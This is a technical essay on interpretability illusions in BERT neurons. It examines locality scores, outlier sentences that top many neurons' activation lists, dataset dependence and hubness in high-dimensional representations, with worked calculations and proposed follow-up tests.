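
This study differed from the earlier experiment in using principal components, which are chosen for their high variance and so may favour broad properties such as length over narrow ones such as songs. It also relied on the judgement of two readers and covered only one corpus. Still, it suggests caution about what counts as a shared meaning. Sentences about dated events from an encyclopaedia share a subject, but they may also share a form, such as opening with a date. A reader cannot tell from the list which of the two similarities grouped them.

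### The locality score

The token test concerns global and dataset-level concepts. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested for local concepts by comparing "meaningful" directions, in which annotators had found a pattern, with directions in which annotators had not. If the patterns come from local semantic coherence, the top sentences of meaningful directions should be more concentrated in activation space than those of the other directions.

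Their locality score measures this by comparing neighbourhoods, in the form of histograms. A histogram is a list of counts, one for each bin. If two histograms have the counts aᵢ and bᵢ in bin i, their overlap is

overlap = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ).

The histograms can be pictured as two bar charts, one drawn on top of the other. In each bin, the shorter bar is the area that both charts cover, and the taller bar is the area that at least one of them covers. The formula divides the total area of the shorter bars by the total area of the taller bars. The ratio is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they have no filled bin in common.

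Here is an invented example with four bins:

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First histogram | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Second histogram | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Maximum | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 14 |

The histograms share 6 of their 10 counts, but their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43, because the denominator includes the unmatched counts from both histograms.

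Meaningful directions had an average score of 0.026, compared with 0.010 for meaningless ones (p = 0.0004). Bolukbasi and colleagues took this as evidence that local semantic coherence produces many of the patterns. The evidence was weaker within individual corpora, and the difference was not significant at the 0.05 level for QNLI (p = 0.090) or Wikipedia (p = 0.064).

One problem with this inference is that both scores are very low. For two histograms with equal totals, an overlap of 0.026 means they share about 5 per cent of their counts, and an overlap of 0.010 means about 2 per cent. Meaningful directions are more local than meaningless ones, but the overlap would probably be much greater if their top sentences typically came from one tight cluster. Most of what the annotators saw may need another explanation, or the score may be too strict to capture looser clusters.

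Second, a high score would not establish that a concept is local. If a direction encoded songs in every corpus, its top sentences would all be about songs. Sentences that share a topic tend to be neighbours, so their neighbourhoods would overlap too. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that matching neighbourhoods alone cannot distinguish a local concept from a global one. The score does connect the patterns people see with closeness in activation space.

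Outlier sentences that rank near the top for many directions could also affect the score, and Bolukbasi and colleagues examined that possibility separately.

### Evidence from other models

Bolukbasi and colleagues asked other researchers to repeat the study on other models. As of October 2026, no published replication on another language model could be found. The closest evidence, from image networks and sparse autoencoders, supports parts of the original result.

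The closest parallel is *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which tests whether neurons in an image network keep their labels when the dataset changes. The network is a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. The labels come from network dissection, which finds the labelled object that best overlaps the image locations where a neuron's activation is highest. The overlap measure, intersection over union, is the formula above with every count equal to 0 or 1.

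They labelled 123 neurons twice, once with the ADE20k dataset and once with Pascal. In the main text, they report that 60 of the neurons received very different labels. For example, neuron 239 was a pool table neuron according to ADE20k and a horse neuron according to Pascal. The supplement gives the number as 69, but this includes some fairly similar pairs, such as "car" and "bus". By either count, about half of the neurons changed meaning with the dataset.

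Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether these neurons were polysemantic, responding, for example, to both pool tables and horses. They checked how well each neuron matched its Pascal label on ADE20k and its ADE20k label on Pascal. For 62 of the 69 neurons, the overlap was below 0.04, their threshold for a match, so they concluded that polysemanticity was not the main cause.

This check is unreliable for objects that are rare in a dataset, because their overlap with a neuron's marked locations can't be large. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 marked locations, which include all 30 of the horse locations in the dataset. The overlap is 30/1,000, or 0.03, so the neuron fails the test for horses even though every horse strongly activates it. The frequency of objects differs greatly between the datasets, with dogs appearing in 12 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images.

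Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar effect for directions fitted to particular concepts. For each of 32 concepts, such as "chair" and "sky", they learned one direction from the ADE20k dataset and another from Pascal. The directions were good at detecting their concepts in the dataset they came from, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same concept was below 0.1, not far above the average of about 0 for unrelated directions. A direction can therefore work well across a whole dataset without being the direction for that concept in general.

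Shi and colleagues describe recent experiments with a result similar to the other half of the BERT finding, that random directions look as interpretable as neurons. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models but kept some of the weights at or near their random starting values. They then measured how well a language model could predict each feature's activation from a written description of the feature. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. However, the partly random SAEs still learned some of their weights, so their features were not purely random directions. An SAE with a random decoder also did much worse than trained ones in a test of whether researchers could use a few features to control the model's behaviour on a specific task.

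### Testing on several corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main practical advice is to test any hypothesis about a unit on more than one dataset. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which introduced a tool for automatically explaining language model neurons, repeats this advice and lists dataset dependence as a limitation of top-activating examples.

Resampling a single dataset doesn't show whether a label holds across datasets. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw 100 new samples from one dataset, label a neuron on each, and collect the most frequent labels until they cover at least 95 of the 100 results. This shows whether a label depends on a few particular images. But if someone applied the method to neuron 221 using only the corpus where its top-activating sentences are about songs, it might well return "songs"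 every time, even though that label isn't global.

The same restriction applies to the mathematical guarantees in their paper. With 10,000 images and one candidate label, for example, the label's measured accuracy is within about 0.014 of its true value with 95 per cent confidence. But the true value is the label's accuracy on the distribution the images came from, so even with unlimited images from one corpus, the guarantee would not cover another.

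Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using datasets that resemble what the network was trained on. This avoids explanations based on inputs the network was never meant to handle, but it doesn't remove the illusion. BERT's training data combined an encyclopaedia with books, which are very different kinds of text. A neuron's top ten sentences from the combined data could all come from one of them, in which case they wouldn't show what the neuron responds to in the other.

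For this reason, it is safer to make a separate list for each corpus before comparing or combining them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses chatbot conversations and web pages to find text that strongly activates neurons in three recent language models, and pools the results. Pooling gives more varied examples, but checking whether a pattern is specific to one corpus also requires a record of each example's source.

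*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) includes a simple version of this check for next-token neurons, which increase the probability of one particular token as the next word. The paper counts how many parts of the Pile each set of top-activating prompts came from, and every set came from at least two. It suggests that these neurons may avoid the illusion, partly because of this variety and partly because they promote the same token whatever the context. The second reason is stronger because it concerns the neuron's effect on the model's output, not only which inputs activate it. Two sources are weak evidence of variety, since prompts from both could still share a narrow context. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one type of text.

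## Sentences that strongly activate many neurons at once

The annotation experiment and the locality score both relied on top-activating sentences, so a few outlier sentences that rank high for many directions could have produced much of both results. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked for this in one of their four corpora, the Quora questions.

### Counting the outliers

The Quora corpus had 164,246 sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how much of an outlier each sentence was by its mean distance to all the others. They also counted how many of the 768 neurons had that sentence among the 10 that activated them most strongly. These top-10 lists have 7,680 places in total.

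The three sentences with the highest mean distance took 56, 40 and 32 places, and each of the 20 most distant took at least 11. The corpus average is 0.047 places per sentence (7,680 / 164,246). If each neuron's ranking of the sentences were random and independent of the others, the chance of any sentence taking 11 or more places would be far below one in a trillion.

The most distant 1 per cent of sentences took 48 per cent of all the places. The rest of this table follows from that figure:

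| | Most distant 1% | Other 99% | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,642 | 162,604 | 164,246 |
| Places in top-ten lists | about 3,690 | about 3,990 | 7,680 |
| Places per sentence | 2.2 | 0.025 | 0.047 |

Sentences in the most distant 1 per cent therefore have, on average, 48 times as many places as sentences overall, and about 91 times as many as sentences in the other 99 per cent.

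Bolukbasi and colleagues picked the 1 per cent of sentences (1,642) that were most distant from the others. If the rankings were random, these sentences would hold only about 1 per cent of the places, so the figure of 48 per cent is strong evidence that sentences far from the others tend to rank high on many neurons. The evidence would be weaker if the team had instead picked the 1,642 sentences with the most places. With random rankings, most sentences would have no places, so that group would hold about 24 per cent of them by chance.

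The top three sentences hold only 128 places, or 1.7 per cent, so a handful of extraordinary sentences doesn't explain the concentration. In all, 4,551 different sentences appear on at least one list, compared with about 7,500 if the rankings were random. Even if all 1,642 outliers are on a list, at least 2,909 of the listed sentences come from the other 99 per cent of the corpus. Those sentences average at most 1.4 places each, so they are easy to overlook beside a sentence with 56.

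The outliers seem to differ from other sentences in the direction of their vectors rather than the length, and an unusual direction can be enough to put a sentence near the top for many neurons. Longer vectors would give larger activations everywhere, but Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the vectors all have a length of about 14, so the squares of each sentence's 768 activations add up to about 14², or 196. They also report that rescaling the vectors to exactly the same length leaves the top sentences much the same.

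The similar lengths also mean that long vectors can hardly distort the locality score, which picks neighbours by dot product. For two vectors x and y of length 14,

(distance between x and y)² = 196 + 196 − 2(x · y),

so the sentence with the largest dot product is also the nearest.

### Why different neurons look alike

On average, 4.8 of the ten sentences on each neuron's list are outliers, which could easily give many lists the same theme. The lists are alike partly because they share identical sentences. A sentence on 56 lists creates 56 × 55 / 2 = 1,540 cases of two neurons sharing a sentence. The 20 most distant sentences create at least 3,751 such cases, whereas random rankings would produce only about 180 in the whole corpus. However, 768 neurons form 294,528 pairs, so these 20 sentences produce only about one case per 80 pairs. If most neurons' lists look alike, it must be mainly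 because they contain different sentences of the same kind.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the outliers share features, including nested quotation marks, film plots and equations. A single kind of outlier could make two unrelated neurons look the same. Suppose one neuron's activation rises with the length of a question and another's with the number of names in it. A question that retells the plot of a film is long and full of names, so film plots might fill both neurons' lists of top-activating sentences. A researcher would then label both as film plot neurons, although a long question without names would activate only the first and a short question about three politicians only the second.

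Many neurons here seem to have the same meaning, whereas neuron 221 seemed to have several. A reader could avoid wrongly concluding that these neurons share a meaning by checking how often each sentence appears across all the lists.

### Shared meaning or shared form

Film plots are a subject, while nested quotation marks are punctuation that could appear in a question about anything. Equations are harder to classify because questions containing them share both a subject and an unusual set of symbols. The film plots may also share a form, since a retold plot is likely to be a long narrative.

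The quotation marks could partly be an accident of file formats. In files that separate fields with commas, a field that itself contains commas or quotation marks goes inside an extra pair of quotation marks, and each mark in the text is doubled, as GNU's *Working With Comma Separated Value Files* explains. For example, the question

`Who said "I think, therefore I am"?`

becomes

`"Who said ""I think, therefore I am""?"`

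A program that treats quotation marks as ordinary characters would pass all six to BERT instead of two. One loading script on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, reads files this way. It loads GLUE, a set of language tasks that includes the Quora questions. Bolukbasi and colleagues don't specify which copy of the Quora data they used, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, some outliers are far from the other sentences because of a conversion error rather than their content.

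Research on ordinary sentences also suggests that form strongly influences BERT's distances. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared the similarity of BERT's sentence vectors with edit distance, the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. The rank correlation was −0.50, so BERT tended to give similar vectors to sentences with similar wording. Human ratings of similarity in meaning had a correlation of only −0.25 with edit distance. Li and colleagues give the example of "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant", which differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Meaning still had some influence on BERT's similarities, which had a correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings.

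Li and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, while Bolukbasi and colleagues used the vector of the classification token, which seems to be a worse guide to meaning. *Universal Text Representation from BERT* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) scored both kinds of vector relative to the best result on each task. When used to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning, the classification token scored 34.1 and the average of all tokens scored 84.5. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) likewise concludes that the classification token's output is unsuitable for comparing sentences by cosine similarity or Euclidean distance.

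The classification token's vector still contains information about meaning. Ma and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read properties such as tense from the vectors, and the classification token scored 90.3 on these tasks. But the distance between two vectors captures this information poorly. Since the locality score relies on closeness, it may often be detecting shared form.

None of these studies looked at outliers separately, but their results make form the more likely explanation for the sentences with nested quotation marks and a serious possibility for the others. Local semantic coherence, as defined earlier, includes both form and topic. The distinction matters when labeling, because "film plots" and "long narratives full of names" lead to different predictions about new sentences.

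### Removing the outliers

To test whether the outliers caused the illusion, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1 per cent of the Quora sentences, and then the most distant 10 per cent. They report that the illusion persisted both times, which is good evidence against their concern that the shared patterns exist only because of a few outliers.

Removing the most distant 10 per cent of sentences could be a much harder and more informative test than removing 1 per cent. Removing 1 per cent vacates 48 per cent of the places on the neurons' top-ten lists, so the average neuron keeps 5.2 of its original ten sentences. If those already shared a pattern, it would still be visible whatever the replacements were like. Removing 10 per cent takes out about 16,400 sentences, more than three times the number that appear on any list, and could have replaced nearly every sentence the annotators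 would otherwise have read. How many it did replace depends on how many places the most distant 10 per cent held, which Bolukbasi and colleagues don't report.

They also give no results for the reduced corpora, such as how often annotators found a pattern or the locality scores. If the share of neurons' lists with a pattern had fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, for example, the illusion would have persisted, but outliers would have caused a substantial part of it.

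The removal test also can't show whether sentences in the middle of a neuron's range have anything in common, because those sentences never enter a top-ten list. Once the most distant sentences are removed from the corpus, each neuron's top ten come from the most extreme of those that remain. The test therefore shows only that patterns continue some way in from the original edge.

The test shows whether the illusion depends on the outliers, but not whether the outliers themselves are locally coherent. The remaining sentences could share patterns even if each outlier were surrounded by unrelated text. Bolukbasi and colleagues don't report a separate locality score for outliers. The themes they list suggest that outliers fall into recognisable kinds, but two outliers of the same kind, such as questions with equations, could be far from each other as well as from the rest of the corpus.

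Evidence from word vectors gives some reason to expect outliers to be isolated. Li and colleagues examined the vectors that BERT assigns to individual words before it processes their context. The vectors for the 100 most frequent words had an average length of 0.95 and an average distance of 0.77 to their three nearest neighbours. For the rarest group, the figures were 1.45 and 1.30, so the words furthest out also had the most distant neighbours. Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps between rare words leave regions of the space where meaning is poorly defined. Sentence vectors from the final layer may behave differently, especially since they all have about the same length.

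The counts and removals cover only Quora questions, which are written by the public and vary widely in punctuation and layout. An encyclopaedia might have fewer outliers, or different ones, such as tables that a program has converted into sentences.

### A direct test of coherence among outliers

To fill this gap, a researcher could measure how much outliers and ordinary sentences each resemble their nearest neighbours. A useful comparison would include three groups of sentences of similar length: distant sentences that appear on many top-ten lists, distant sentences that appear on none, and sentences at a typical distance. Comparing the first two groups would show whether appearing on many lists matters once distance is held constant.

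Testing whether closeness in BERT's space corresponds to anything else requires a measure of resemblance that is independent of BERT's activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe a suitable task in which a judge sees five short texts, four of which activated the same SAE feature, and has to identify the intruder. The researchers did the task themselves and were correct 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Their scores for 56 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a model could probably do most of the judging.

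For outliers, the judge would see a sentence, its three nearest neighbours and an intruder. The choice of intruder determines what the result means:

| Intruder | What the judge can use to find it |
|---|---|
| Random sentence from the corpus | Meaning or form |
| Sentence with the same form but a different subject | Meaning |
| Sentence with the same subject but a different form | Form |

A random intruder would make outliers seem more coherent than they are. If four sentences have nested quotation marks and the fifth has none, anyone can pick out the fifth without understanding any of them. The second row is the real test of shared meaning. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 65 per cent accuracy in one group and 50 per cent in another, the researcher would need about 170 questions per group.

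It would take less work to score the resemblance with a separate embedding model, which converts texts into vectors for comparison. Paulo and Belrose tried a version of this with a small model, but its scores correlated at only 0.48 with people's. This method might be good enough for a first pass over all 1,642 outliers, with people checking a sample.

The choice of neighbours also needs care. In a space with many dimensions, most points are similar distances apart, so a point slightly closer to the centre can become the nearest neighbour of many others. Such points are called hubs, and they need not be meaningfully close to their neighbours (*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, 2025). Hubs are near the centre and appear on many lists of neighbours, whereas the Quora outliers are far from it and appear on many lists of top activations. An outlier's nearest neighbour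 might still be a hub, in which case the two would probably have little in common.

Hubs are common. *GICDM* (2026) measured them in several sets of image representations. Even in the least affected set, the most frequent 1 per cent of images appeared in lists of five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10 per cent of images appeared in none. The researcher should therefore count how many neighbour lists each sentence is on, which *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) calls its *k*-occurrence, and repeat the analysis without the sentences that have the highest counts. Comparing outliers with ordinary sentences whose neighbours are equally far away would also help, because low coherence among outliers might otherwise only reflect the distance to their neighbours.

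A second test could use Quora question pairs, which need no new judges because they are already labeled as duplicates or not. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "quora"* lists 404,290 pairs. Suppose one question in a duplicate pair is an outlier containing an equation, and the other asks the same thing in words. If meaning determines where BERT puts them, the second question should be close to the first and probably an outlier too. If form matters more, the second should be among the ordinary questions.

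The researcher could also edit the outliers, for example by replacing six quotation marks with two, and run them through BERT again. If a sentence that was on 56 lists drops to one or two, the quotation marks caused most of its high ranks. Something else in the sentence is responsible if it stays on most of the lists. This test would settle the question about file formats, whichever copy of the data the original study used.

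Researchers would have to repeat all of this on the other three corpora and report the pattern rates and locality scores before and after each removal. In newer language models, they would also have to treat the first token of a text separately, because it often has extreme activations. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that these also occur at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops.

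## Why a few inputs reach the top for many units

Inputs far from a dataset's average tend to score high on many directions, even unrelated ones, because of the geometry of dot products. A modest difference in distance is enough to produce counts like those among the Quora questions.

### How distance from the mean affects scores

Let μ be the mean of all the representations in a dataset. Each representation x is then μ + δ, where δ is the input's deviation from the mean. Its projection score on a direction v is

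x · v = μ · v + δ · v.

The first term is the same for every input, so it can't change their order. Only the second term affects the ranking.

Suppose that v has length 1 and points in a random direction, and that δ has length r. Rotating the whole space leaves dot products unchanged, so one can rotate it until δ lies along the first axis. Then δ · v is simply r times the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The average of (δ · v)² is therefore r²/d. Since v is as likely to point one way as the other, the average of δ · v is zero, and its standard deviation is

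r / √d.

In hundreds of dimensions, the values of δ · v over random directions are also close to normally distributed. Doubling an input's distance from the mean doubles the spread of its scores.

### A worked example

If nearly all of 100,000 inputs in 768 dimensions lie at a distance of 10 from the mean, their scores have a standard deviation of 10/√768, or 0.36. The top ten are the highest 0.01 per cent, which in a normal distribution lie more than 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. An input therefore needs a score about 3.72 × 0.36 = 1.34 above the average to enter a top ten.

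| Distance from the mean | Standard deviation of scores | Cut-off in standard deviations | Chance of entering one top ten | Expected lists out of 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 4.65 | 0.0002% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 3.72 | 0.01% | 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 3.10 | 0.1% | 0.7 |
| 15 | 0.54 | 2.48 | 0.7% | 5 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 1.86 | 3.1% | 24 |

Doubling an input's distance from 10 to 20 multiplies the expected number of top-ten lists it appears in by about 300, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. The same input should also be among the bottom ten for about 24 directions, since its scores spread equally above and below their mean.

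The figures in the table apply when outliers are too few to affect the cut-off. If 1 per cent of the inputs were at a distance of 15, the cut-off would rise to 1.40, and each of them would be on 3.7 lists instead of 5. Together, they would hold about 48 per cent of the places, the same share that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for the most distant 1 per cent of Quora sentences. The match is partly luck, since the Quora corpus is larger and its outliers vary in distance, but it shows that outliers can fill about half the places without being extraordinarily distant.

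The advantage grows with the size of the corpus. An input at a distance of 15 is 6 times as likely as a typical input to enter a given unit's top ten in a corpus of 1,000 inputs, 66 times as likely in a corpus of 100,000, and about 765 times as likely in a corpus of 10 million.

*Understanding and Improving Proximity Graph based Maximum Inner Product Search* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect in four datasets of music, word and image vectors. Liu and colleagues found the ten items with the largest dot products for each of 1,000 queries. The longest 5 per cent of vectors took between 87.5 and 100 per cent of the places. In the music data, a vector at the 95th percentile was only 1.16 times as long as the median. Liu and colleagues calculated that this ratio gives the longer of two random vectors just a 56 per cent chance of having the larger dot product, if both products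 are positive. But an item has to beat nearly the whole dataset to enter a top ten, so a small advantage in each comparison has a large effect on which items get in. In samples from one of the image datasets, the longest vectors took a greater share of the places when the sample was larger.

Random directions probably can't account for all of this. If the longest 5 per cent of the music vectors were 1.2 times as long as the rest, the calculation above would give them only about 39 per cent of the places, but the observed share was 89.5 per cent. The queries may have pointed in similar directions, which would favour the same items repeatedly. Liu and colleagues also measured length from the origin instead of from the mean.

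That difference matters for BERT, whose sentence vectors nearly all have a length of about 14 but can still be at different distances from their mean. Suppose, for illustration, that the mean vector has a length of 10. The average squared distance from it is then 14² − 10² = 96, so a typical distance is 9.8. A sentence vector at right angles to the mean is √(14² + 10²) = 17.2 away from it. In a corpus of 100,000 sentences, that sentence would be on about 13 of 768 lists, even though its vector is about the same length as the others.

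### Where real neurons differ

The expected counts are averages over random directions, but neurons are fixed axes, so the number of lists an input is on also depends on how its deviation is divided among the neurons. Suppose an input is at a distance of 20 and every neuron has the same cut-off of 1.34. If the whole deviation lies along one neuron, the input can be on only that neuron's list. If the deviation is spread evenly, it is 0.72 or −0.72 on every neuron, and the input is on no list. The maximum is about (20/1.34)², or 222 lists, which occurs when the deviation just passes the cut-off on 222 neurons and is zero on the others.

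For distances to differ widely, the neurons must also be related in some way. If all 768 varied independently and normally with the same spread, inputs would hardly differ in their distance from the mean. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, explain that the average distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, while the standard deviation of the distances stays roughly constant. In the worked example, that standard deviation would be about 0.26. The most distant of 100,000 inputs would be only about 11.1 from the mean and would be expected to appear in 0.3 lists.

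One sentence appeared on 56 lists of top inputs for BERT neurons, so the neurons don't behave independently. Nikolaev and Padó found that the neurons of a closely related vector are extremely correlated, which suggests one reason. If many neurons rise together along the first principal component, an input far out on that component will be near the top for all of them.

The cut-off for a real neuron may also differ from the one in the example, which assumes that scores on a direction are normally distributed across inputs. A real neuron might be near zero for most inputs and very active for a few. Those few would fill its list, and a distant input with no special connection to that neuron would be unlikely to appear on it. Neurons also differ in scale, so a dimension with outsized values can make an input very distant without putting it on many lists, as with input C in the invented table.

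### Corners of the convex hull

An input far from the mean is more likely to rank high, but whether it can ever rank first depends on where the other inputs are. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins, and its corners are the pins where the band bends.

An input that isn't a corner is a weighted average of inputs that are. Suppose p = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c. For any direction v,

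p · v = 0.5(a · v) + 0.3(b · v) + 0.2(c · v).

In any direction, p's score is an average of the scores of a, b and c, so at least one of them scores as high as p, and p can at best tie for the highest score. Every corner scores higher than all other points in some direction.

This direction does not have to be a neuron. Input B in the invented table is second on all four units, but it is still a corner because it scores highest on the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with 4.9 compared to 2.05 for the next highest input, D.

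*Stolen Probability* (2020) applies the argument to the output of language models. A model scores each possible next word by the dot product of the word's vector with a vector for the preceding text. A word whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the other words' vectors can therefore never receive the highest score.

In practice, this may exclude few or no items. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) describes a test that searches for a vector on which a given item beats all the others. If such vectors exist, the test finds the largest ball that fits inside the region they form, which gives a minimum size for that region. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running that test's code on two language models and finding no word that could never come first.

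Theory also suggests that few points lie inside the hull when there are many dimensions. According to *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2016), if points are drawn evenly from a high-dimensional ball, all of them are likely to be corners, provided the sample isn't too large. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) gives a similar result for samples that grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. Neither result necessarily applies to 100,000 sentences in BERT, because their vectors aren't spread evenly through a ball.

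Even if almost every input is a corner of the hull, some come first far more often than others. In the worked example, an input at a distance of 20 would come first for roughly 1.5 per cent of random directions, about 1,500 times the average. An input must be a corner to come first, but one inside the hull can still be on many top-ten lists. For example, if three inputs have scores of 1, 2 and 3 along a line, the middle one is never first but is always in the top two.

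### Hubs lie at the other end

Distance from the mean also affects lists of nearest neighbours, but in the opposite way, because the points near the mean appear in the most lists. A point's *k*-occurrence is the number of times it appears among the *k* nearest neighbours of other points. The average is always *k*, but in high-dimensional data a few points, called hubs, often appear in far more lists than that, an effect known as hubness.

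Radovanović and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 random points from a normal distribution. They counted each point's 5-occurrence, which is the number of other points that have it among their 5 nearest neighbours. They then measured the skewness of these counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and rises as a few points appear in more of the neighbour lists. The skewness was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. In 3 dimensions, a point's 5-occurrence had almost no correlation with its distance from the mean (−0.05). In 100 dimensions the correlation was −0.87, so the hubs, the points with the highest counts, were those closest to the mean. In 50 real datasets, which often contain several clusters, hubs tended to be near the centre of their own cluster.

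The reason is that two unrelated deviations in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras, as *GICDM* explains, the squared distance between two such inputs is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre:

‖x − y‖² ≈ r_x² + r_y².

For a given x, the closest y is then the one with the smallest r_y. Dot products with a random direction favour the largest r instead:

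| Distance from the mean | Lists of nearest neighbours | Lists of top activations |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Many | Almost none |
| Typical | Some | Few |
| Long | Almost none | Many |

Antihubs are points that appear on few or no neighbour lists, and Radovanović and colleagues identify them with distant outliers. The sentence that appears on 56 of BERT's top-ten lists may well be an antihub.

*Down with the Hierarchy* (Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman, 2025) states instead that hubs form at the extremes of high-dimensional data. This conflicts with the correlations above if "extreme" means far from the centre. The claim makes more sense if "extreme" means unusual, because very few points in a high-dimensional normal distribution are close to the mean.

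### Hubs in current models

Across the 16 combinations of dataset and image model that *GICDM* covered in 2026, the 1 per cent of images that appeared most often on neighbour lists did so up to 16.6 times as often as average, and up to 31 per cent of images appeared on none. Without hubness, the figures would be slightly over 2 times and under 1 per cent. Removing the hubs doesn't help, because the next most central points take their place.

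*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* examined neighbour lists and dot-product rankings in five language models, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. It used 50,000 short texts from each of three corpora and defined a hub as any item that appeared on at least 100 top-ten lists.

Every model had hubs when the texts' final-layer vectors were compared by straight-line distance. Pythia had 404 on texts from the Pile, while OLMo had 41. The hubs tended to be neighbours of texts with unrelated meanings, as one would expect if they were hubs because of their central position rather than their content.

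The dot-product rankings came from the models' predictions, where each text's vector acts as a direction and the tokens in the vocabulary are ranked along it. Each model had about 500 hubs, and the most common one appeared on 11,715 to 19,255 of the 50,000 lists, depending on the model and corpus. These hubs were mostly frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and commas. They were also sensible guesses, since Pythia's first choice for a text from the Pile was right 39 per cent of the time when it was a hub, compared with 28 per cent for other tokens.

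So an item can top many dot-product rankings as a result of training. Here the directions are far from random, since the model learned them together with the token vectors to predict text. A high top-*k* count in a hidden layer could likewise reflect something the network learned, such as a general response to quotations, and the geometry of random directions doesn't rule this out.

### The neighbours of an outlier

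The next table shows how far an outlier can be from its neighbours, depending on the cosine similarity of their deviations from the mean.

| Pair | Cosine | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two typical inputs (both at 10) | 0 | 14.1 |
| Two typical inputs | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| An outlier (at 20) and a typical input | 0 | 22.4 |
| Two outliers (both at 20) | 0 | 28.3 |
| Two outliers | 0.5 | 20.0 |

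Two outliers with a cosine of 0.5 are further apart than two typical inputs whose deviations are unrelated. An outlier is closer to another outlier than to an unrelated typical input only if the cosine between the two outliers is above 0.375. Random deviations in 768 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of only 0.036, so a cosine that high would almost never occur by chance. An outlier's nearest neighbours are therefore either other outliers that share a strong property with it or typical inputs that share almost nothing with it.

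Even in the first case, the evidence for local semantic coherence comes from sparse data. If two questions about film plots are 20 apart, their similarity is weak evidence of what sentences between them would be like. A denser corpus might fill that space with more questions about film plots, or with long questions about something else.

Outliers can share top-activating lists without being close together. A theorem from Liu and colleagues gives the distribution of one vector's score on a random direction when another vector's score is known. If one of the two outliers with a cosine of 0.5 scores exactly 1.34 on a direction, the other's score averages 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.63. The second outlier then has a 14 per cent chance of reaching the cut-off, compared with 3 per cent when the first outlier's score is unknown.

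A list can therefore have a common theme even if its members are far apart. This may be why locality scores in the BERT study were low even for directions where annotators found a pattern.

### Centring and normalisation

Researchers often transform vectors before comparing them, and the choice affects whether distant inputs keep their advantage:

| Transformation | Ranking on one neuron | Advantage of distant inputs |
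|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean from every vector (centring) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation | Unchanged | Remains, but different inputs may count as distant |
| Divide each vector by its length (normalisation) | Changes if lengths differ | May remain |
| Centre, then divide each vector by its new length | Usually changes | Disappears on random directions |

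Normalising BERT's vectors without centring them barely changed its top sentences, so differences in vector length don't explain why a few sentences reach the top for many units. Distance from the mean could still be the cause, because normalisation doesn't change a vector's angle to the mean.

In the language model study, normalisation reduced the number of hubs among Pythia's vectors for texts from the Pile from 404 to 156. The number stayed at 41 in OLMo and fell from 181 to 180 in OPT, presumably because those models' vectors already had similar lengths. In the image and audio data in *GICDM*, putting all the vectors on a sphere reduced the average over-representation of the most frequent 1 per cent from 8.8 to 6.0 times. Points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs, but real data is still denser in some parts of the sphere than in others.

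Centring before normalisation would be a more direct test for BERT. Every input would then be at a distance of 1 from the old mean, so all inputs would have the same spread of scores on random directions. Some inputs could still reach the top *k* for many neurons if those neurons' rankings are correlated.

This transformation makes poor lists of top-activating examples, however. Suppose one input deviates from the mean by 0.1, entirely along one neuron, and another deviates by 20, including 5 along the same neuron. The second activates the neuron far more strongly, but after centring and normalisation the first ranks higher, with a score of 1 against 0.25. A list meant to explain the neuron should rank inputs by their original activations, because those are what the rest of the network receives. The transformed ranking is more useful as a comparison. If a theme such as film plots is common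 in the original lists but disappears from most of the transformed ones, its inputs probably ranked highly because they were far from the mean.

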